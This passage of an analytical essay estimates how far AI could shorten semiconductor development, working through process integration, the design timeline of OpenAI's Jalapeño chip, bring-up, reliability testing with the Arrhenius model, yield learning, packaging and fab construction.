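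Virtual fabrication could reduce the number of full runs more directly. Software simulates a sequence of manufacturing steps in three dimensions, so engineers can see, for instance, how a slightly tapered hole affects the metal that later fills it. Each simulation in Kanarik's game took less than ten minutes. The researchers tried 35,000 random recipes to measure the odds of success, a test that would have cost at least $35 million with real wafers. But they had adjusted their simulator to match real etching data only qualitatively. Such a simulator can rule out bad ideas, but engineers still need wafers to find the final settings.

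Researchers are trying to make etching simulation more accurate and faster. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) deals with calibrating a simulator from only a few microscope images of real cross-sections. *EPreNet* uses a neural network to predict the shape of an etched feature faster. Most earlier networks predict only a few key measurements, according to the paper. As with device simulation, engineers lack calibration data for new materials.

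The same shortage affects virtual metrology, in which software estimates film thickness or etch depth from a machine's sensor data. Fabs physically measure only a sample of wafers, so these estimates can reveal problems on the rest and speed up analysis. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists the difficulties as scarce measurements, machины that drift and models that work on one tool but not another. All three are worse in development, where engineers deliberately keep changing the process. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) builds its model from only about 14 fabrication runs, roughly the number of cycles in the constructed stage.

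These results make it plausible that AI reduces the number of learning cycles, but they measure costs, film properties or prediction errors rather than the size of that reduction. Chipmakers could compare the number of full runs in projects with and without AI, but they have little reason to publish what they find.

### Secret data, shared pilot lines and the design kit

Chipmakers treat their recipes and failures as trade secrets. Even Lam's game ran on a proprietary simulator. A language model trained on public text may be able to explain why etches fail in general but not predict how a particular fab's machines will behave. An established chipmaker can give the model decades of its own records, but a startup has to generate data or obtain it from a partner. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports that Rapidus licensed its 2nm process from IBM and sent more than 150 engineers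 to IBM's research site in Albany during 2023 and 2024 to learn it. About 80 of them later worked on transferring and tuning the process in Japan.

Few places can run these experiments. A pilot line needs most of a fab's equipment and must also accept unfamiliar materials. Intel, TSMC and Rapidus work with imec, whose line also serves its own research. If AI leads every team to request more test wafers, the teams will wait longer. Suppose AI halves the number of cycles from 16 to eight, but each lot waits three more weeks to start. The stage then takes 128 weeks instead of 104, and the speedup drops from a factor of 2 to 1.6. Companies could add pilot lines, though these take years to build and equip.

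Process integration ends with a process design kit that designers can use for products. AI can fit the kit's device models quickly, but those models must describe how much transistors vary between wafers and between lots. Engineers can measure that variation only by running several lots through an unchanged process. If they find a serious fault and change a step, they may have to repeat the measurements.

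Rapidus reported working transistors in July 2025 and delivered its process design kit to early customers less than a year later, in the first quarter of 2026. But IBM had announced the underlying process in 2021, and Rapidus had not published a yield by mid-2026. For a process without such a head start, it is reasonable to reserve four of the 16 cycles in the hypothetical stage for confirming a fixed process. If AI halves only the other 12, the stage takes ten cycles, and the speedup is 1.6 instead of the 2 from halving all 16.

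### Estimated speedup for the stage

| | Old process | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles that change the process | 12 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Cycles that confirm it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fabrication per cycle (weeks) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Analysis per cycle (weeks) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total (weeks) | 208 | 180 | 138 | 60 |
| Stage speedup | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The inputs to these estimates are judgments. The low estimate suits a device whose materials are new to the fab, such as a two-dimensional transistor, because simulators have little data on those materials to learn from. Imec wrote in January 2025 that there was still no clear solution for doping two-dimensional transistors, and nobody can say how many cycles it will take to find one. The four-year baseline is probably also too short for such a device.

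The central estimate of 1.5 assumes that AI eliminates a third of the cycles that change the process and halves the time spent on analysis. Kanarik's halving of costs is weak support for a larger saving, because it concerned one simulated step and may have left the number of rounds almost unchanged. On the other hand, today's models contain knowledge that the algorithms in that study lacked. The central estimate fits a device that adds a few steps to a process the fab already knows well.

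The high estimate, a speedup of 3.5, assumes that virtual fabrication can predict most of the interactions between steps, that researchers chose a material partly because it is easy to integrate, and that fabs use more short runs or give the test wafers priority. Even if engineers planned every step correctly and analyzed the results instantly, the four confirmation cycles would each need a ten-week run, which would limit the speedup to 5.2.

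Process integration would take 3.5 years in the low case, 2.7 in the central case and 1.2 in the high case. If the earlier estimates for discovery and device design also hold, and the last four stages do not change, the whole path would be about 1.1, 1.3 and 1.8 times as fast, respectively.

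## Circuit design and checking before manufacture

Designers can start on a product once the foundry has released its process design kit. They work almost entirely on computers and don't have to wait for wafers, so AI should help them more than it helps process engineers. In June, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had taken its first AI chip, Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from its own models. That is half the 18 months that the constructed 15-year path allows for this stage, but the nine months leave out some of the work, and AI was only one reason for the speed.

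### The steps before tape-out

Architects write a specification that sets how many processing cores and how much memory the chip will have, and how data will move between them. They compare possible designs by simulating the programs they want the chip to run. For an AI chip, they might find that extra cores would sit idle waiting for data, and use the space for faster memory connections instead.

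Logic designers turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how values move between the chip's small storage elements on each clock tick. RTL code resembles software, and language models can write it in much the same way.

Verification engineers look for cases in which the code does not do what the specification requires. They can test some circuits on every possible input. For example, a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible input pairs, and a computer can try them all. With 64-bit numbers there are 2^128 pairs, far too many to try, and the behavior of a whole chip also depends on what it did earlier. Engineers therefore choose tests, prove certain properties mathematically, and usually stop when new tests rarely find faults. AI can write tests and trace failures to their cause, but if the same AI also wrote the design,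 it may have misread the specification the same way both times, and its tests would then miss the error.

Physical designers use software to translate the code into standard cells, which are ready-made logic gates, then place the cells and wire them together. On a chip running at 1 GHz, a signal has a billionth of a second to get from one storage element to the next. Moving cells to shorten one slow route can lengthen another, so designers repeat the process many times. A single run on a large block can take a day or more. In the last step, sign-off, they check the layout against the foundry's rules, confirm that it still matches the code, and test its timing across the permitted temperatures and voltages.

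These steps overlap. Physical designers try out early versions of the code. The team eventually declares an RTL freeze, after which it changes the logic only to fix faults.

Wang's hypothetical chip project gives a rough idea of how the calendar time divides. Of the time before tape-out, specification and writing take 21%, verification and debugging 50%, and integration and physical checks 29%. In an 18-month stage, that is about four, nine and five months. Real projects can divide their time quite differently. OpenAI, for example, seems to have spent about seven months hiring and working on the architecture before anyone wrote RTL.

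### Late projects and faulty first chips

In the 2024 edition of Wilson Research Group's survey for Siemens, which sells chip-design software, 75% of chip projects finished late. Planned schedules are therefore as poor a baseline here as they were for Samsung's gate-all-around process. Only 14% of projects achieved first-silicon success, meaning that their first chips were good enough for production without a respin.

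The constructed path assumes a 40% chance of a respin, but the survey's figure for first-silicon success implies 86%, which suggests that 40% is too low. Some companies may have planned a second version from the start, so the share of projects with serious faults could be lower than 86%. Still, preventing respins may be the most valuable thing AI can do in this stage, although the time is saved in the next stage and a company that uses AI only to tape out sooner misses that saving. If a respin adds nine months, an extra month of checking saves time on average when it lowers the chance of a respin by more than 11 percentage points.

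### Jalapeño's timeline

Jalapeño runs finished AI models and does not train them. OpenAI designed it with Broadcom, a chip company that helps other firms turn their designs into products. The text of OpenAI's announcement says the nine months run from initial design to tape-out, while the summary at the top says "from design to production". Production had not begun, however, and OpenAI had only engineering samples.

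ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (August 2026), which covers OpenAI's talk at a chip conference, counts the nine months from the first RTL. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, August 2026) dates the start of design work to mid-2024, when OpenAI was first hiring the team, and the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months later. OpenAI's partnership with Broadcom is slightly older. The companies said in October 2025 that they had been working together for 18 months, which puts the start around April 2024.

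| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About April 2024 | OpenAI and Broadcom start working together | The companies' statement |
| Mid-2024 | First hires; design work begins | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | First RTL | Nine months before tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach the laboratory | Three months of testing by late August |
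| August 2026 | A revised version is in the fab | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | First deployment (planned) | OpenAI |
| Late 2027 | Most of the scheduled output | Shan and colleagues |

ServeTheHome's timeline has OpenAI's coding model running on the chip in early 2026, which does not fit with the first chips arriving in May, so one of the dates is in doubt.

Calculating a speedup also requires knowing how long such a chip usually takes. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布首颗自研推理芯片Jalapeño，九个月流片创行业最快记录* (2026) gives 18 to 36 months to tape-out for an ordinary high-performance chip, but cites no source. For Apple's M-series processors, it gives 24 to 36 months, counted from project approval. The closest match for Jalapeño is therefore the 16 months since the first hires.

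The next table uses 27 months, the middle of the range, as the old time to tape-out. For the time after tape-out, it uses OpenAI's planned 13 months to first deployment and 25 months to the bulk of the output, on the assumption that an ordinary project would take as long.

| End point | Old time (months) | Speedup counting from first RTL | From first hires | From start of work with Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
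| Tape-out | 27 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| First deployment (planned) | 40 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Most of the output (planned) | 52 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The speedup for the same chip can therefore be reported as 3.0 or 1.2. The 3.0 is too high because it compares time measured from the first RTL with time measured from project approval. If a typical chip takes 18 to 36 months, the speedup from first hires to tape-out is between 1.1 and 2.3. *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut typical development timelines in half, which is correct for the 16 months only if a typical chip takes 32.

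The last two rows of the table are based on plans. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published in late August, said the company was still qualifying the chip for production and expected to begin deployment by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* says Broadcom expected Microsoft and other partners to have the first chips in commercial use by then, with significant volume following in 2027. As of early December, there was no public report that deployment had begun.

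OpenAI's lead in design has not carried over to the later stages. Nvidia taped out its Rubin chip in October 2025, one month before OpenAI's Jalapeño and on the same generation of TSMC's process, according to Shan and colleagues. By late August 2026, about ten months later, Rubin systems were starting to ship to customers, while OpenAI still had only samples.

### Reasons for the speed

OpenAI says its models helped the team explore possible circuits and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying them. At the conference, its engineers said they started with an incomplete specification, settled it as they went along, and made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze. Late changes are normally risky because engineers have to verify the design again each time. If AI let the team repeat verification with little effort, they could start writing RTL before settling every detail,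 which would save calendar time.

Most of the published numbers, however, measure improvements to the chip rather than time saved. Shan and colleagues report that AI reduced the area of the matrix units, which do most of the multiplication, by 10% and the area of another type of calculating unit by 8%. ServeTheHome mentions a 56% improvement over a human design for one multiplier but doesn't make clear whether that means size, speed or power. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans*, OpenAI's president says the models found optimizations that would have taken designers weeks. Saving four weeks would shorten the 16 months by about 6%. But the optimizations might not have saved any time, since a team without AI might have skipped them and taped out a slightly larger chip on the same day.

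Arithmetic circuits are also especially well suited to AI design. The multiplier works on 16-bit numbers, so a computer can check a new version against every possible input. The AI can therefore try thousands of unusual designs with little risk that a faulty one gets through. The parts of a chip that coordinate memory and communication are much harder to check.

Broadcom's contribution is just as hard to measure. Axios reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom supplied expertise in connectivity and other areas. OpenAI credits Broadcom's experience in turning a design into silicon, and Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* lists Broadcom's implementation, networking and packaging among the reasons for the record. 虎嗅网 adds that the two companies worked in parallel instead of handing over a finished design, and that the project's leader came from Google's AI chip team. Shan and colleagues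 take the schedule as evidence that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also mention a lot of money, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. They note that Meta and Microsoft have spent much longer on their own AI chips with less success.

Google's engineers designed the company's first AI chip, the TPU, without generative AI. Google reported in 2017 that the chip had taken 15 months from design to deployment in its data centers. Jalapeño will have taken 22 months from its first RTL if OpenAI meets its deadline, and longer if earlier design work is counted. If manufacture, testing and installation took six of Google's 15 months, its engineers reached tape-out in nine months, the same time OpenAI took.

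The TPU was a far simpler chip, though. Google used a mature 28-nanometer process and ordinary memory, and mounted the chip on a card that plugged into its existing servers. Jalapeño combines in one package a 3-nanometer computing die as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, a separate die for its connections, and the newest generation of stacked memory. OpenAI simplified some parts, such as the network that moves data around the chip, and didn't need to maintain compatibility with older products. Matching the TPU's pace was still a considerable achievement.

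The range of times for ordinary projects gives a rough estimate of how much AI sped up OpenAI and Broadcom's work. If they would have taken 18 months without AI, like the fastest ordinary projects, then AI made them only 1.1 times as fast. If they would have taken 27 months, it made them 1.7 times as fast. Broadcom's experience and OpenAI's money are reasons to favor the lower figure, while the chip's complexity and the team's newness are reasons to favor the higher one.

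Later projects may gain more from AI, because OpenAI designed Jalapeño with earlier generations of its models. In August, OpenAI described its second chip as deep in development. According to 虎嗅网, that chip is due in 2028, with a new one every year after that. Manufacturing and deployment probably constrain this schedule more than design does, since OpenAI would not need to wait so long if it could bring chips to market as fast as it can tape them out.

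### Redwood and the vendors' figures

The company Architect Labs reports a much shorter time than OpenAI does. According to Peddie (2026) in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, the company's AI system generated an accelerator called Redwood Nano in less than two weeks, including the RTL, verification material, drivers and routines for running AI models. The design already runs a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure.

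An FPGA lets a team skip the physical layout of a new chip, the foundry's sign-off checks and tape-out. Engineers can also fix a fault the same day by loading a corrected design, so they can stop checking much earlier than a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on masks. Peddie calls Redwood a prototype and a projection.

Suppose AI could nevertheless do as well on a large commercial chip. If writing and verification normally take nine of the 18 months and AI cuts them to two weeks, the stage still takes nine and a half months, because architecture and layout take as long as before. The stage is then about 1.9 times as fast.

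The company Verkor.io used an AI agent to design a complete processor core, which in simulation performs about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011, according to a summary on daily.dev. The team laid it out with an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometer process, and no one has manufactured it. The team estimates that a production-ready design would still take five to ten experts. They found that the agent sometimes went down debugging dead ends that a person would have avoided, and that the computing power it needed grew faster than the complexity of the design.

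The 10- to 50-fold gains that Wang collected from the makers of design tools also measure different things. Some are reductions in a program's running time, and others are reductions in the hours an engineer spends on a job. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys sped up mask calculations, but these come after tape-out, so speeding them up does not shorten circuit design.

Even within this stage, making a task 50 times faster instead of 10 times faster hardly matters. If verification takes half the stage's time, making it 10 times faster speeds up the stage by a factor of 1.82, and making it 50 times faster raises that to 1.96.

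### Designing around a new device

Jalapeño's designers used an established manufacturing process that already had standard cells and accurate transistor models. Designers working with a new device may have neither.

Designers first have to create a cell library, which contains hundreds or thousands of logic gates and lists each gate's delay and power use at many combinations of temperature, voltage and load. Software can calculate these values from the device models in the process design kit, but errors in the models carry over into every value. Early models change often as process engineers learn more, and after each change the designers have to recalculate the library and fix the chip's timing again. AI could do much of this rework, but engineers would still have to measure test circuits, which take about three months to make, to find out whether the latest models are right.

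A transistor made from an atom-thin material is still a switch, so designers can use the ordinary digital tools once they have a complete library. The imagined memory cell is harder to design for because it calculates with electrical currents. Its results are analog, meaning they can take any value in a range, and are never exact.

Suppose 256 cells feed their currents into one wire, and a circuit at the end measures the total. If each current is off by a random 5%, the typical error in the total is 5% × √256, or 0.8 of one cell's current. A circuit that has to distinguish totals that differ by one cell's current would get more than half of them wrong. The designers could use fewer cells per wire, measure more coarsely, or correct the errors later in software. If the variation turns out to be 10%, they may have to choose again and redo much of the design.

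Such circuits are also slow to verify because engineers have to simulate continuously changing currents and voltages, which takes far longer than simulating ones and zeros. Engineers also have no single correct output to compare the results with, so they have to judge how much error the AI models can tolerate. These circuits can't be given the complete check that made it safe for AI to redesign Jalapeño's multipliers.

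AI also has fewer public examples to learn from in analog design than in software, and for a new device there may be none. If the device models are good enough, it can still search for a design by simulating thousands of variants of the circuit that reads the cells. Much of the chip would be ordinary digital logic, such as the parts that control the cells and communicate with other chips, and the experience from Jalapeño should carry over to those parts.

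### Estimated speedup for the stage

The shares in the table are assumptions based loosely on Wang's, with architecture listed separately. The speedups are judgments. The last row assumes that new circuit blocks and their models take 40% of the design time for a chip built around a new device, and that AI makes this work 1, 1.3 or 2 times as fast. The other 60% is ordinary digital design.

| Work | Share of old time | Low | Central | High |
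|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and specification | 20% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Writing the logic | 15% | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Physical layout and sign-off | 30% | 1.05 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Whole stage, digital chip on an existing process | 100% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Whole stage, chip built around a new device | 100% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

For a digital chip, the low estimate of 1.2 is close to the bottom of the range for Jalapeño. It suits a company that uses AI mainly to make its chips better, or one whose engineers check all of the AI's work as thoroughly as they would a new colleague's. The central estimate of 2.0 is a little above the top of that range because AI models have improved since 2025. It would rise to 3.0 if writing and verification took no time.

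The high estimate requires AI to run most of the layout process and compare whole architectures by itself, with engineers reviewing the results. A large AI chip that used to take 27 months to reach tape-out would then take about six. This seems possible for a company that accepts some risk of a respin, but no one has yet done it with a chip of that size.

The constructed path involves a new device, so the last row applies. The time for circuit design falls from 1.5 years to 1.3, 0.9 or 0.5. If we also apply the estimates for the earlier stages and leave validation, ramp and software unchanged, the whole path becomes about 1.1, 1.4 or 2.0 times as fast, respectively.

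## Silicon testing, reliability qualification and the manufacturing ramp

The first chips usually arrive several months after tape-out. OpenAI waited about six months for the first Jalapeño chips and was still qualifying the design for production three months after that. The three validation jobs that follow have different bottlenecks.

| Job | Question | Chips tested | What mostly takes the time |
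|---|---|---|---|
| Bring-up | Does the design work? | Dozens | Tracing faults to their causes |
| Production testing | Does this unit work? | Every chip made | Seconds or minutes per chip on a testing machine |
| Reliability qualification | Will chips of this design last? | Dozens to hundreds | Weeks of continuous stress |

### Bring-up

In bring-up, engineers power the chip for the first time, check its clocks and memory connections, and run small programs before moving on to full AI models. They then repeat the tests across the permitted range of voltages and temperatures. Faults are much harder to trace than before tape-out, because engineers can see any signal in a simulation but only those the designers made accessible in a real chip.

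AI can write test programs, search logs for the first sign of a failure and suggest which circuit caused it. *Intelligent Methods for Test and Reliability* describes earlier machine-learning methods that tune a chip's settings until it meets its specification, or pick out the few variables that matter. But *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) found little research on using AI effectively to validate and debug finished chips, so any estimate of how much AI could speed up bring-up is largely a guess.

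Avoiding a respin with a software workaround saves months, compared with weeks for faster debugging. In the constructed path, a 40% chance of a nine-month respin adds 3.6 months on average. If AI finds workarounds for a quarter of the chips that would have needed a respin, the chance falls to 30% and the average delay to 2.7 months. AI can also reduce the risk of a second respin by helping the team find all the serious faults in the first batch of chips.

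### Production testing

Even when the design is correct, a stray particle or a badly etched hole can ruin a chip. Manufacturers therefore test every chip on the wafer and again after packaging.

The Dutch chipmaker NXP studied whether it could drop some of these tests. According to Wang, the chips in the study went through 41 to 164 tests each, and NXP proposed removing 42% to 74% of the tests for some of the chips. Wang warns that this does not mean an equal cut in test time, because some tests take much longer than others. For example, suppose a chip goes through 100 tests in ten seconds, of which 60 take 0.02 seconds each and 40 take 0.22 seconds each. Dropping the 60 shorter tests would cut test time by only 12%.

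Shorter tests mainly raise throughput. Cutting a chip's test time from ten seconds to five makes that chip ready only five seconds sooner, unless chips are queuing for the testers, in which case it also shortens the wait.

The study also did not prove that the remaining tests would catch as many faulty chips. A test can look redundant because the defect it detects was absent from the sample. Suppose one chip in 100,000 has a defect that only one test can find. A sample of 50,000 chips has a 61% chance of containing no chip with that defect, and the test would then appear useless. If the company dropped the test and shipped a million chips, about ten would have the defect. New kinds of defect can also appear later, when a machine drifts or an engineer changes a manufacturing step.

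Manufacturers already miss too many faulty chips. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that, for every type of computing chip, the rate of faulty chips found in data centers is at least ten times the industry's target. Some of these chips produce wrong results without an error message, which could spoil a long AI training run before anyone notices. The NSF workshop report suggests using AI to find the affected machines from patterns in their behavior. That would make data centers more reliable but would not bring a new chip to market sooner.

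Engineers will probably need more tests at first for a chip with a new kind of device. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Rethinking Chip Reliability For Harsh Conditions*, Natalian Der of Teradyne, which makes testing machines, says more manufacturers now start by running chips under realistic conditions to uncover unknown failure mechanisms, then use the results to improve the earlier tests. AI could speed up the analysis, but engineers would still have to wait for the failures to occur.

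### What a 1,000-hour stress test represents

A chip that passes every production test can still wear out. Over the years its insulators break down, electric currents push metal atoms out of place, and its transistors become harder to switch on. Engineers can't wait ten years to find out how long a chip lasts, so they age samples faster by running them at high temperature, and often at raised voltage. The standard test takes 1,000 hours at 125°C.

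To convert test hours into years of use, engineers rely on the Arrhenius equation, which chemists developed to describe how temperature affects the speed of a reaction. The acceleration factor (AF) is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents:

AF = exp[(Eₐ ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Eₐ is the activation energy, which describes how strongly the aging process depends on temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electron-volts (eV) per kelvin. Both temperatures are in kelvin. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a test at 125°C (398 K) and normal use at 55°C (328 K). Eₐ ÷ k is then about 8,120 K, and the difference between the two fractions is 0.000536 per kelvin. Their product is 4.35, and e^4.35 is about 77. The 1,000-hour test therefore represents 77,000 hours of use, or 8.8 years.

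Engineers can finish sooner by testing at a higher temperature. At 150°C the acceleration factor is 258, so a 300-hour test also represents 8.8 years. Texas Instruments notes that most modern chips get this shorter test. It saves 29 days without AI, so an estimator should check whether the historical baseline already assumes the shorter test.

The next table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

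| Activation energy | Temperature in use | Acceleration factor | Use represented by 1,000 hours at 125°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 eV | 55°C | 77 | 8.8 years |
| 0.5 eV | 55°C | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 1.0 eV | 55°C | 500 | 57 years |
| 0.7 eV | 85°C | 9.8 | 1.1 years |

AI chips in a busy data center may run closer to 85°C than to 55°C. At 85°C, the standard test simulates little more than a year of use, so the manufacturer has to raise the test voltage or test for longer.

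The number of chips tested matters too. According to NASA (2023), testing 45 chips for 1,000 hours at 125°C can establish with 90% confidence that less than 5% of a batch is defective. If none of the 45 fails, Analog Devices' formula gives an upper limit of about 660 failures per billion hours of use, also with 90% confidence. At that limit, a data center with 100,000 chips would have about 580 failures a year.

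Testing more chips would lower this limit, but it can't replace testing for longer. Testing 1,000 chips for 45 hours gives the same number of chip-hours as testing 45 chips for 1,000 hours. But with an acceleration factor of 77, 45 hours of testing is equivalent to only about five months of normal use, so the shorter test would reveal nothing about wear that begins later.

### Why a new device needs its own numbers

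The 0.7 eV value is a convention based on experience with silicon chips. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2022, revised August 2025), the industry's qualification standard, tells engineers not to use its tests "indiscriminately". If they suspect a new failure mechanism, they first have to learn how it responds to stress.

The imagined memory cell could fail in ways that the standard test does not measure correctly. Its stored resistance might drift with an activation energy of 0.5 eV, so the test would cover 2.6 years of use instead of 8.8. Each write might wear the cell slightly, so that the number of writes matters more than the temperature. Or its material might crystallize at 125°C but not at 55°C, so the test would reject a device that would last for years in normal use.

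*A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007) explains that degradation can also involve several chemical steps, each with its own activation energy, and that engineers can only hope a single Arrhenius curve fits well enough. A process that hardly matters at 125°C may cause most of the failures at 55°C.

To measure the activation energy, engineers have to run cells until they fail at two or more temperatures. If the cells last 300 hours at 150°C and the true activation energy is 0.7 eV, they will last about 1,000 hours at 125°C and about 3,900 hours, or more than five months, at 100°C.

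The team could save time by skipping the test at 100°C, but small measurement errors would then have a large effect on the lifetime estimate. The cells last 3.3 times as long at 125°C as at 150°C. If the team measures a ratio 20% too low, it will calculate an activation energy of 0.57 eV and conclude that 1,000 hours at 125°C represent only four years of use. If the measured ratio is 20% too high, the team will conclude that the same 1,000 hours represent 17 years, and the chips may start to fail at half the promised age.

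AI may be able to choose more informative tests. In *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification*, Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov (2026) describe software that sets the voltage, current, temperature and duration of each round of stress based on how the chip has responded so far. A test succeeds if the transistors degrade enough to measure before something else destroys the chip. Over 5,000 simulated tests, the success rate rose from 20% in the first 500 to 54% in the last 500.

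More successful tests would mean fewer wasted samples, but Elhagrasy and colleagues did not measure whether this saved calendar time. Each round of stress still lasts 50 to 200 hours. The software also assumes that engineers can directly observe damage to the wiring and insulators. It has to be trained on a simulator because 5,000 real tests, even at 50 hours each, would take 28 years on a single test station. Building that simulator requires knowing how the device fails, which engineers have yet to learn for a new device.

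AI might also predict the result of a 1,000-hour test from the first 300 hours. Customers would have to accept the prediction in place of the full test, and estimates should count the time saved only if the prediction proves as reliable as the test.

### Yield learning

During the ramp, engineers raise the yield by finding the most common defects and tracing them to particular machines or steps. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and any defect ruins the chip it lands on, so the yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the defects per unit of area.

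Large AI chips need a manufacturing process with far fewer defects than small chips do. At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, 61% of one-square-centimeter phone chips would work, but only 2% of eight-square-centimeter AI chips would. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the yields would be 90% and 45%. A process can therefore be ready for phone chips long before it can make large AI chips economically. Designers reduce the problem by including spare cores, so that they can sell chips with a few faults.

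AI can speed up the search for defects. *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (Dekhovich, Smith and Soloviev, 2026) presents software that chooses where to measure a wafer next and stops once the type of defect is certain enough. It identified defects with 98.4% accuracy and cut measurement time by about 40%. But if inspection takes five days of a 120-day cycle, this saves only two days, less than 2% of the cycle. AI would save more time by identifying the right cause on the first attempt, because a wrong correction can add months while new wafers go through the fab.

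The industry association SEMI is more optimistic. Its *From Hype to Impact* (2025) forecasts that AI will raise yield and equipment uptime by up to 20% if fabs overcome common obstacles. If yield rose from 50% to 60%, for example, a fab would get 20% more working chips from the same number of wafers and reach its target volume sooner, provided it could package the extra chips.

TSMC's 2nm process, the latest large example of a ramp, brought in only 8% of wafer revenue three quarters after volume production began. Over the last of those quarters, TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4%. The analyst 紀緯明, quoted by 蘇, attributes the fall mainly to the early stage of the 2nm ramp, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) also links it to larger shipments of 2nm chips. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC has been raising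 production at three facilities at once, which is very unusual for a new process, and that output should reach at least 100,000 wafers a month by 2029.

An individual AI chip can reach its target volume much earlier than the process as a whole, though its designer must still compete with other customers for wafers.

### Equipment, packaging and memory

Higher yield can't raise output much if the fab has too few machines. Even at TSMC, new spending takes years to add much capacity. TrendForce reports that the company expected its 2026 capital spending to add little to output that year and only slightly more in 2027. In the short term, TSMC relies on getting more from its existing fabs. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that the company is converting 5nm equipment to make 3nm chips.

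The chips also need packaging. A large AI processor often combines several computing dies and stacks of memory in one package, and a fault in any part can make the whole package fail. Suppose a package contains four dies and eight memory stacks. If each part has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, 89% of the packages will work, but at 95% only 54% will. AI could help engineers find assembly faults, but a company whose packaging line can't meet demand still needs more equipment.

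Packages are also getting larger. 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, reports that TSMC is mass-producing packages five times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. It is developing versions nine and 14 times that area. Parts with different thermal properties can strain one another as a package heats up, so each new size may need its own learning cycles and stress tests.

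Memory is another possible bottleneck. If each processor needs eight memory stacks and suppliers can deliver 80,000 stacks a month, the company can finish at most 10,000 processors a month, even if it has enough computing dies for more. Wccftech lists memory among the components in short supply and reports that TSMC expects shortages to last through 2027. A chip built from the imagined memory cells might avoid this bottleneck if those cells could store most of an AI model.

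Demand for AI contributes to these shortages, so AI progress could slow the ramp as well as speed it up. A startup with a new chip has to compete for equipment, packaging and memory with much larger companies that order years ahead.

### Building a new fab

If no existing fab has the space or equipment, the ramp takes much longer. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach mass production, according to Focus Taiwan. SemiWiki quotes him as saying there are "no shortcuts". By his estimate, the two stages together take three to five years.

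Some current projects look faster. 张 reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced an additional 3nm fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. However, work on the site may have started before the announcement, and volume production can begin well before the fab reaches full capacity. TSMC also already makes 3nm chips and has experienced construction teams in Taiwan. A fab for a new process would lack at least the existing production experience.

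Building a fab can take much longer in an unfamiliar place. 3DTested's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*, relaying a Nikkei report, says that the first part of TSMC's Arizona site took nearly five years to build, compared with about two years for a fab in Taiwan. It attributes the difference to labor problems, rising costs and cultural barriers. That fab began commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. By October 2026, TSMC had finished building the second Arizona fab and was installing equipment. Production there was planned for the third quarter of 2027, earlier than first scheduled.

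AI can shorten construction schedules. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* describes a North American project in which AI scheduling identified more than 90 possible improvements, including better uses of resources, and shortened the schedule by two months, or 10%. If construction and ramp together take four years, two months is only 4% of the total.

### Mask calculations and fab throughput

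Before a fab can make a new chip, engineers have to calculate the patterns for its masks. According to NVIDIA, this takes at least 30 million processor-hours for a typical set of masks. NVIDIA (2024) reported that in tests with TSMC and Synopsys, these calculations ran 45 times faster for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times faster for conventional ones.

If a foundry assigned 40,000 processors to one set, the work would take 750 hours, or about a month. At 45 times the speed, it would take 17 hours. Most of this gain comes from running the calculations on graphics processors. NVIDIA reports that generative AI then doubles the speed, which would save about eight more hours.

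The wafers would still spend about 120 days in the fab, so cutting the calculation from a month to less than a day would make the two steps together at most 1.25 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the fab was already starting the first layers while computers worked on masks for later ones. NVIDIA also argues that faster calculations shorten the development of new processes, because engineers have to recalculate masks when they change a process. That benefit belongs under process integration.

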